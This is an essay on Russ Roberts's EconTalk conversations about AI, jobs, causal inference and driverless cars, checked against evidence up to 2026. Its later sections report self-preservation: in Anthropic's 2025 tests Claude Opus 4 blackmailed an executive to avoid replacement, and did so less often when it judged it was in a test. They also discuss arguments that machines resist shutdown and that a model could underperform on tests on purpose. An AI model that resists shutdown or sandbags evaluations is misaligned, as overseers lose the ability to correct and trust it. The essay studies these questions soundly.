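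Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, was more cheerful when he discussed his book *The Inevitable* in June 2016. Roberts, "just to play pessimist for a minute", asked him whether AI was really so exciting. He called thermostats that learn their owners' habits and a car that can park itself or beeps when it leaves its lane "not transformative applications". Afflictor's *Our Jobs Into The Future Will Be To Invent Jobs* reproduces the exchange.

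Kelly replied that the most successful technologies become invisible. He said that Sears sold a 15-pound Home Motor around the 1920s to run a household's appliances, while a modern home has about 50 motors that nobody notices. He predicted that drivers, who already command the power of 250 horses, would one day also command 250 minds, and that farmers and factories would buy artificial intelligence over a grid as they buy electricity. He expected it to change life more than the Industrial Revolution had.

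Roberts was right about the gadgets, and invisibility alone is poor evidence of importance, because useless technology also goes unnoticed. Electric motors measurably raised factories' output even when nobody noticed them. By that measure, AI had not yet done much in 2016, when American productivity was growing slowly. But Kelly was talking about AI's later effects, which could hardly be judged from a beeping car.

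Roberts then turned to jobs, which he called "a recurring theme" of the programme. He found it ironic that people worried about AI and employment when American unemployment was 5%, though he added that they were "legitimately worried about what might be replaced by what". Afflictor's blogger objected that the figure missed long-stagnant wages and people who were struggling. The objection is fair, since the unemployment rate does not measure pay.

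A remark Roberts made on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z helps explain why he was fairly calm about automation. He said that trade and innovation are both ways of getting more from less and of creating new opportunities. An economist who thinks of a robot as something like a cheap import will expect the country as a whole to gain from it, even though it replaces some people's work.

Kelly answered that people would keep inventing new jobs. Nobody in ancient Rome wanted to watch cartoons on the way to Athens in an air-conditioned vehicle, and no Victorian boy dreamed of designing video games. Once people know how to do a new job well, he said, they will automate it and invent another. Roberts read out a passage he found "so beautiful" from the book. In it, Kelly wrote that machines free people to ask what humans are for, and forecast that it would be "many generations" before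 a robot could answer.

How well people would live in Kelly's world depends on how long each new job takes to automate. Suppose people invent 100 kinds of job every year. If each takes 40 years to automate, people will have about 4,000 kinds to choose from at any time. If each takes four years, they will have about 400, and many will disappear before workers finish training for them. Bessen's weavers needed decades of stable technology before their skills brought them better pay, so faster automation could end a job before its wages rise.

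### Athey on prediction and causes

Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who had also worked for Microsoft's search engine Bing, worked on subjects closer to Roberts's long-standing interests. Econlib (2016) announced her interview with a joke about how often he complained about the limits of statistics. In EconTalk's *Susan Athey on Machine Learning, Big Data, and Causation* (2016), released on 12 September, she explained how economists could combine machine learning with their own methods to measure the effect of a minimum wage or a new drug.

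Prediction and causation can give opposite answers from the same data. Imagine a 200-room hotel that charges more when a convention is in town:

| Night | Price | Rooms sold | Rooms it would sell at the other price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | $100 | 90 | 40 at $200 |
| Convention | $200 | 140 | 190 at $100 |

A program that is given only the prices and the rooms sold learns that every extra $10 goes with five more rooms. It predicts well, which is all a taxi company needs to guess how full the hotel is tonight. But if the owner raises the price to $200 on a quiet night, hoping to sell 140 rooms, the hotel sells 40 and takes in $8,000 instead of $9,000. Raising the price by $10 actually reduces sales by five rooms. The program found the opposite pattern because the convention raised both the price and the number of guests.

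The owner could find the real effect by tossing a coin each day to decide whether to add $20. Companies such as Google and Amazon run experiments of this kind, but economists often can't. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) described one alternative, which is to look for a cost that changes the price but has nothing to do with demand. Suppose the hotel's laundry bill goes up and it adds $20 to the price of every room. If it then sells 10 fewer rooms a night, each extra dollar reduces sales by half a room, which is the real effect. The method fails if the cost affects guests in some other way, such as when the laundry also starts returning dirty sheets.

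Machine learning does not remove this difficulty. A programmer can test a prediction on data the program has not seen, but nobody can observe the same night at both prices, so an estimate of a causal effect cannot be checked in the same way. Athey thought the new methods were most useful when the economist had to allow for many other factors, such as the weather, the season and the day of the week, and did not know how they combined.

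Roberts wondered why economists didn't get results as reliable as those of technology companies. These companies can repeat an experiment on millions of users the next day, but no government would set minimum wages at random. Athey gives another reason in her chapter: economists often try dozens or hundreds of versions of an analysis and report two or three. If a policy has no effect and a researcher runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Athey proposed having an algorithm search openly on one part of the data, then estimating the effect on another part.

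Her remedy addresses selective reporting, one good reason for Roberts's distrust, but it cannot fix a study that has overlooked something like the convention. Economists still disagreed about how much the new tools would help. In Marginal Revolution University's *How Will Machine Learning Impact Economics?*, the Nobel laureate Guido Imbens was optimistic about using them to estimate how effects differ from person to person. His fellow laureate Joshua Angrist, whom Roberts had challenged in 2014, was much less hopeful. Athey predicted that machine learning would have a dramatic effect on economics "within a short time frame" and that systematic model selection would become standard practice. In Conversations with Tyler's *Russ Roberts on Life as an Economics Educator* (2019), Roberts was still asking whether data manipulates people.

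### Brooks on driverless cars and slow change

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He said in WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'* (2016) that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were wrong to fear robots. In EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (24 September 2018), he told Roberts that people both overrate and underrate innovation.

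Brooks's argument follows the futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. In a 2017 essay, he used GPS as an example. The American military began launching the satellites in 1978 to guide weapons, nearly cancelled the programme several times, and first used it in war in 1991. Hardly anyone in 1978 expected joggers and pizza drivers to use it.

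In the essay, Brooks imagined showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who also came up in the interview. Newton could not have guessed that it needed recharging, and might well have thought it could turn lead into gold. Brooks argued that people cannot see the limits of a technology far beyond their own, so they assume it can do anything. This is a good reason to distrust confident stories about superintelligence, including comforting ones.

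Brooks also thought that predictions about jobs were wildly premature. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) highlighted his attack on the forecast that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. In one version of the forecast, the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from a million to 50,000. Brooks replied that no robots were then doing that work. He also made a claim that is easier to check, that no program could understand a one-page program as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

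He had published predictions about driverless taxis on 1 January 2018. He said that a service with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours would come to a major American city no earlier than 2021, and that one able to pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within a restricted area would come no earlier than 2032.

Most driving is easy, but a driverless car also has to handle rare events. Americans had roughly one road death for every 100 million miles they drove. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 years to cover that distance.

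The MIT historian David Mindell had already raised related doubts with Roberts in the EconTalk episode *David Mindell on Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). After decades of robots in the deep sea, in space and in war, he said, people still supervised them closely and few were fully autonomous. But supervision can also fail, as it did in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software had repeatedly changed how it classified her, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

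Brooks told Roberts that truly intelligent robots would take much longer than people expected, which would give everyone time to adapt. The evidence for this is strongest for technologies that need new machinery, because cars and factories last for years before their owners replace them. Software, by contrast, can reach millions of people in a day. If a program learned to do office work well, nobody would need to build a robot to use it, so office workers would have much less time to adapt than taxi drivers.

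### Mitchell on common sense

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, discussed her book *Artificial Intelligence* with Roberts in the January 2020 episode *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence*. She accepted that AI had made progress in many areas, but argued that machines' "learning" was unlike a person's because they could do only narrow tasks and transferred little of what they learned to similar ones.

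Her book describes a program that the AI company DeepMind trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The program came to play better than people, but its performance collapsed when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, a change that a human player would hardly notice.

Mitchell's student Will Landecker found a similar weakness in a network he had trained to tell whether a photograph contained an animal. It did well partly by detecting blurred backgrounds, which are common in animal photographs because photographers tend to focus on the animal. As in the hotel example, blur predicted an animal in the training photographs, but blurring a picture of an empty field would not add one. Mitchell also warned in her book about bias, such as face-recognition systems that make more mistakes with darker-skinned people.

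Mitchell thought that machines lacked the common sense people use without noticing. Preposterous Universe's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense* gives two examples: knowing that tables are solid and that a tree won't walk across the street. A driver who knows this can ignore the tree and watch the child beside it. A self-driving car that has only learned from past scenes may work well until it encounters an unfamiliar one.

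In his 2014 conversation with Marcus, excerpted on Afflictor, Roberts had said that people declare some task forever beyond computers and then, when computers learn to do it, move on to another complaint. This charge applies less to Mitchell's objection than to most, because Mitchell's comes with a test of whether the machine can still do the task when it is changed slightly. But a machine could pass that test without thinking as people do, and it would still be useful and perhaps dangerous.

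Mitchell was sceptical that AI threatens human existence, and discussed her reasons with Harris, in *Existential risk from AI*. In a *New York Times* essay in October 2019, she had argued that a machine without common sense would not be superintelligent, so it made little sense to fear one that was brilliant at everything except understanding what people meant. Bostrom's paperclip machine, however, does understand what people mean. Mitchell's stronger point was that nobody knew how to build a machine with that much understanding, or how its goals would work if they did. Asked how far off human-level AI was, she liked the answer of another researcher, Oren Etzioni, which was to take your estimate, double it, triple it and then quadruple it.

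## What Roberts said after ChatGPT, and how the earlier forecasts turned out

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next words of a text. On 6 March 2023, a little over three months after ChatGPT's release, Roberts told the neuroscientist Erik Hoel that he had become frightened of AI. EconTalk published the conversation on 3 April as *Erik Hoel on the Threat to Humanity from AI* (2023).

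### What alarmed Roberts in 2023

In a 2023 EconTalk interview, Roberts called Hoel "the first person who has actually caused me to be alarmed" about AI. He recalled the Bostrom interview and said he had been a sceptic who used to tell people to "just unplug it if it gets out of control".

A chatbot played a large part in persuading Roberts. Microsoft added it to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, and a *New York Times* reporter had a long conversation with it. It told him its secret name was Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Roberts called the exchange "one of the creepiest things I've ever read" and wondered at first whether the reporter had written Sydney's answers himself.

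In one essay, Hoel imagined several extinct human species sitting round a campfire and inviting *Homo sapiens* to join them because its tools would be useful. Roberts said the scene made the hair on the back of his neck stand up and made him more open to the analytical arguments.

Neither Sydney nor the campfire analogy is strong evidence about superintelligence. Even Hoel thought Sydney was too erratic to carry out a plan, and the campfire analogy, like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, leaves out the thousands of years in which people accumulated their advantages. But Roberts had a good reason to reconsider, because a machine that surprised its makers was no longer a thought experiment, as it had been in 2014, and by 2023 he could read what one had written.

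He still had doubts, and said that in his "saner moments" he saw a primitive text-completion program that felt sinister only because he was reading human motives into it. He also suggested that a machine without feelings would have no desires. Hoel replied with a simpler version of Bostrom's argument. If a very intelligent machine is told to carry a box across a room, it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or giving it another task, because the box would then stay where it is. The machine has that reason whether or not it feels anything.

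Hoel wanted companies to give each new model a broad test and stop before one beat every human on every part of it. Roberts teased him for being naive, because a company could train its model to do badly. Roberts, who favours small government, considered limiting the size of corporations. He called this "a repugnant thought to me" but said he might accept it if the human race were at stake.

Roberts also borrowed an argument from Nassim Taleb, a writer on risk, that people facing possible ruin should not simply choose the option with the best average result. The ruin Roberts had in mind was human extinction. Suppose a bet doubles a gambler's money nine times out of ten and otherwise takes all of it. On average, each round returns 1.8 times the stake. But a gambler who bets everything each time has only a 35% chance of having any money left after ten rounds, and about a one in 200 chance after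 50.

This is a better argument than the one from Sydney, because it doesn't require extinction to be likely. But it doesn't establish how small a risk must be before we can ignore it, and limits on AI have dangers too. Roberts had touched on those dangers when he and Hoel compared AI with climate change, warning that some people want to gain power.

His next guests on the subject took opposite sides. In EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), released on 8 May, Yudkowsky insisted that everyone on earth would die once AI became smarter than people. A week later, in EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Cowen, an economist, answered that people worried about AI had not made a convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom and empower the state.

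### Roberts in February 2026

When Cowen came back on 24 February 2026, he and Roberts discussed jobs and universities. Neither man raised extinction, so Roberts gave no sign of whether it still alarmed him. In the transcript, he enjoys the technology and worries about its effect on people's lives (EconTalk, 2026).

Roberts found AI extraordinary to use, especially as a tutor that never gets tired or bored. He had no doubt it would make the world richer, perhaps enormously. He said he would never choose a human driver over a driverless car, but he worried that cab and truck drivers might lose their jobs too quickly for the political system to handle. He also thought that telling young people to learn to code had probably been bad advice.

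Cowen expected new work in energy, medical trials and law. Roberts broadly agreed that growth would create opportunities, but objected that having more goods and services is only part of being better off. He said that work is also a source of meaning and that people want careers in which they can grow. He was now asking whether people would be happy in the world AI was creating, ten years after he had asked Kelly in 2016 whether AI was really so exciting.

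He also doubted that AI would be good at government, which is "almost inherently about trade-offs". Cowen said he would vote for one of the leading AI models over most current leaders. Officials could test part of this disagreement by comparing a model's advice with that of human advisers and checking which predictions came true. But a new airport may help a million travellers and ruin the sleep of a thousand neighbours, and no test can establish how much that sleep is worth.

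### Marcus and Mitchell on what software could do

Marcus told Roberts in 2014 that transformative machines were a long way off and that the exponential progress had been in hardware, not software. "A long way off" is too vague to judge, but his claim about software no longer holds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks.

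In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling continued for another year, the figure would grow about tenfold, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Faster chips account for some of the progress, so Marcus can still say that software relies on hardware, but he can't say that only hardware is improving.

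Marcus was closer to right about how to build such systems. He wanted to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, and today's models often solve problems by writing and running ordinary programs. He has also kept his position on risk. In a discussion with Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he called extinction unlikely but thought machines could cause mayhem because nobody knows how to make them do what people want.

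Mitchell told Roberts in 2020 that machines could do only narrow tasks and transferred little of what they learned. That was a fair description of a game-playing program that failed when someone moved its paddle a few pixels, but it does not fit models that write code, summarise contracts and explain jokes without separate training for each. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, and they are also improving on work that is hard to score.

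Her complaint about common sense is harder to judge. Employers want a success rate well above 50%, and reliability matters more when nobody is checking. When METR introduced its measure in 2025, the tasks that models could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those they could complete half the time. So a model may do a week's work and then make a baffling mistake, which is the kind of unevenness Mitchell described. But she gave that unevenness as a reason to think that human-level AI was very distant, and had liked Etzioni's joke about taking an estimate and doubling, tripling and quadrupling it, which would turn five years into 120. Progress since 2020 has made even the original estimates look too cautious.

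### Autor and Brooks on jobs and driverless cars

Autor argued in 2014 that tacit knowledge, the things people can do but can't explain, would protect many workers. One of his examples was writing a persuasive paragraph, which language models now do in seconds. They learned to do this from enormous amounts of human writing, much as Domingos had expected. Autor recognized that machines could learn this way but underestimated how much they would learn to do.

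Another of his examples, cracking an egg on the rim of a bowl, has held up better. The internet contains billions of pages of text but no comparable record of what people's fingers feel and do. Tacit knowledge has therefore protected manual skill from automation better than office skill, a difference Autor's theory did not predict.

The job figures show the same pattern, though the effects are still small. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, published by *Fortune* in December 2026, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. According to Goldman, AI was hurting employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Marketing and design depend on judgement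 and persuasion, which Autor had expected to protect workers' jobs.

His forecast that skilled trades would survive looks much better. Goldman estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above their previous trend. Cowen told Roberts that well-paid professionals might suffer most. He imagined a consulting partner who earns $1.4 million a year having to move to Houston and work for an energy company for $300,000. He worried mainly that such people would hate the change and have a lot of political influence.

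Brooks had a mixed record. In 2017 he mocked the forecast that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years, and Goldman's figures show nothing close to that scale. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis with fixed stops and restricted hours would not reach a major American city before 2021. But he said that a driverless taxi service that picked people up and dropped them off anywhere within a restricted area would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024.

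Brooks, who grades his own predictions every New Year's Day, has objected that remote workers still help the cars when they get stuck. That is a reasonable objection to calling the cars fully autonomous. But they take passengers to their destinations with no driver inside, and one remote worker who helps many cars is much cheaper than a driver in each. In the ordinary sense of his prediction, the date Brooks gave was about eight years too late.

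Brooks was closer on how fast driverless cars would spread. In February 2026, Roberts was still saying that drivers would be displaced eventually. Cowen pointed out that passengers were not paying the full cost of a Waymo ride, and that truckers also load cargo and deal with customers. Brooks's promise that everyone would have time to adapt is less reassuring for programmers. In 2017 he had said that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first class. By 2026, models could do work that would take a skilled programmer a day.

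### Hanson and Bostrom on the machines themselves

Hanson was wrong about which technology would come first. Language models do work that he expected brain emulations to do, and building them did not require scanning a brain. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and Jones would add that a wiring diagram leaves out the molecules.

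But his economic argument does not depend on emulation. Language models are just as easy to copy, and if they could do everything a worker can, they would put the same pressure on wages. The explosive growth he forecast has not happened, but he allowed perhaps a century for it, so it is far too early to call that forecast wrong.

Hanson also expected many competing firms to advance together, while Bostrom feared that one project would pull far ahead. So far, several companies have stayed close to one another, which favours Hanson's view. This is weak evidence about what would happen if machines did most of the work of improving themselves. Hanson remains calm about that possibility. Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson puts the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world below 1%.

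Researchers now test Bostrom's warning about unintended goals in experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published tests of 16 models from several developers. In one test, a model managing email at an invented company received information that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had given it the goal of preserving itself.

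Instrumental convergence would explain this, because a model cannot finish its task if it is replaced. But models were also trained on many stories in which a threatened machine turns on its makers, and they may have been imitating those stories. Either explanation is a problem for an owner who wants a machine to accept being switched off. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the percentage does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

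Anthropic also asked Claude to consider whether the situation was a test. Claude used blackmail in 55% of runs when it concluded that the executive was real, and in about 7% when it concluded that it was in a test. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a machine that behaves well under observation and badly when it matters. Claude was not a skilled deceiver, since it wrote out its reasoning where researchers could read it. But the difference between the two rates makes Danaher's puzzle about safety tests a practical problem.

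Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of aims that people did not intend, was low. METR reviewed the report in October 2026, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

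Bostrom's full scenario, in which a machine takes over the world, remains untested. The models of 2026 differ from his paperclip machine because their makers do not write a single goal into them. Like his machine, though, they usually understand what a user means. If limited ability is the main thing keeping people safe, as METR thinks, the doubling times in its other report are a reason to worry.

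### How Roberts's own objections have held up

Roberts's old advice to unplug a dangerous machine worked on Sydney. Hoel told him that Microsoft had shortened the chatbot's conversations and stopped it from talking about itself, and that it was much less strange afterward. Roberts asked whether a future chatbot might undo such changes, and Hoel said that current ones could not. Developers can still switch off their models, but the Anthropic tests show that a model may try to stop them. Somebody must also notice the problem in time, and METR was not sure that anyone would.

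His argument about wages has held up better. He told Hanson that cheap machines would raise the value of complementary labour, and data-centre construction work is an example. But subtracting Goldman's 208,000 layoffs from its 319,000 construction jobs doesn't give AI's net effect on employment, because the layoff figure counts only layoffs that companies blamed on AI and omits people whom companies would otherwise have hired. Graphic designers also can't quickly become electricians, and builders leave when a data centre is finished.

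None of this tests Hanson's case, in which machines can do every task. Roberts's best remaining reply is that people will pay for human company. In 2026 he argued that firms hire consultants partly to talk to real human beings about their organisation. Cowen agreed, but thought consultancies could provide this with a third of their current employees. Demand would then have to triple to keep them all in work. Evidence from the next decade can show whether customers will keep paying extra for a person.

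Roberts made a similar claim about teaching. He is president of Shalem College, where students who have come back from war read the *Iliad* together, and he did not think a 15-week conversation with a machine could replace that. Cowen suggested letting students take one course with AI, in a group if necessary, and seeing what they thought. The experiment could show how much they learned and whether they wanted another course, but if the point is to read about war with someone who has been through it, better software can't provide that.

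None of this evidence can resolve Roberts's doubt from 2011, that a mind may be more than its physical parts. Language models can write, reason and program even though no one has settled what a mind is. They are not copies of brains, so they cannot show whether a copy would behave like the original, and their success doesn't show whether they feel anything. Hoel, who studied consciousness for his doctorate, told Roberts he doubted that language models feel anything, but said science had no agreed way to find out.

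In 2011 Roberts had used his religious belief to question whether Hanson's machines were possible, but by 2023 he was using it to explain why building them might be a disaster. He told Hoel that some people in the industry would see AI that replaced humanity as simply humanity's next stage. Roberts did not want something "better" to replace human beings, because he believed they have a special role in the world.
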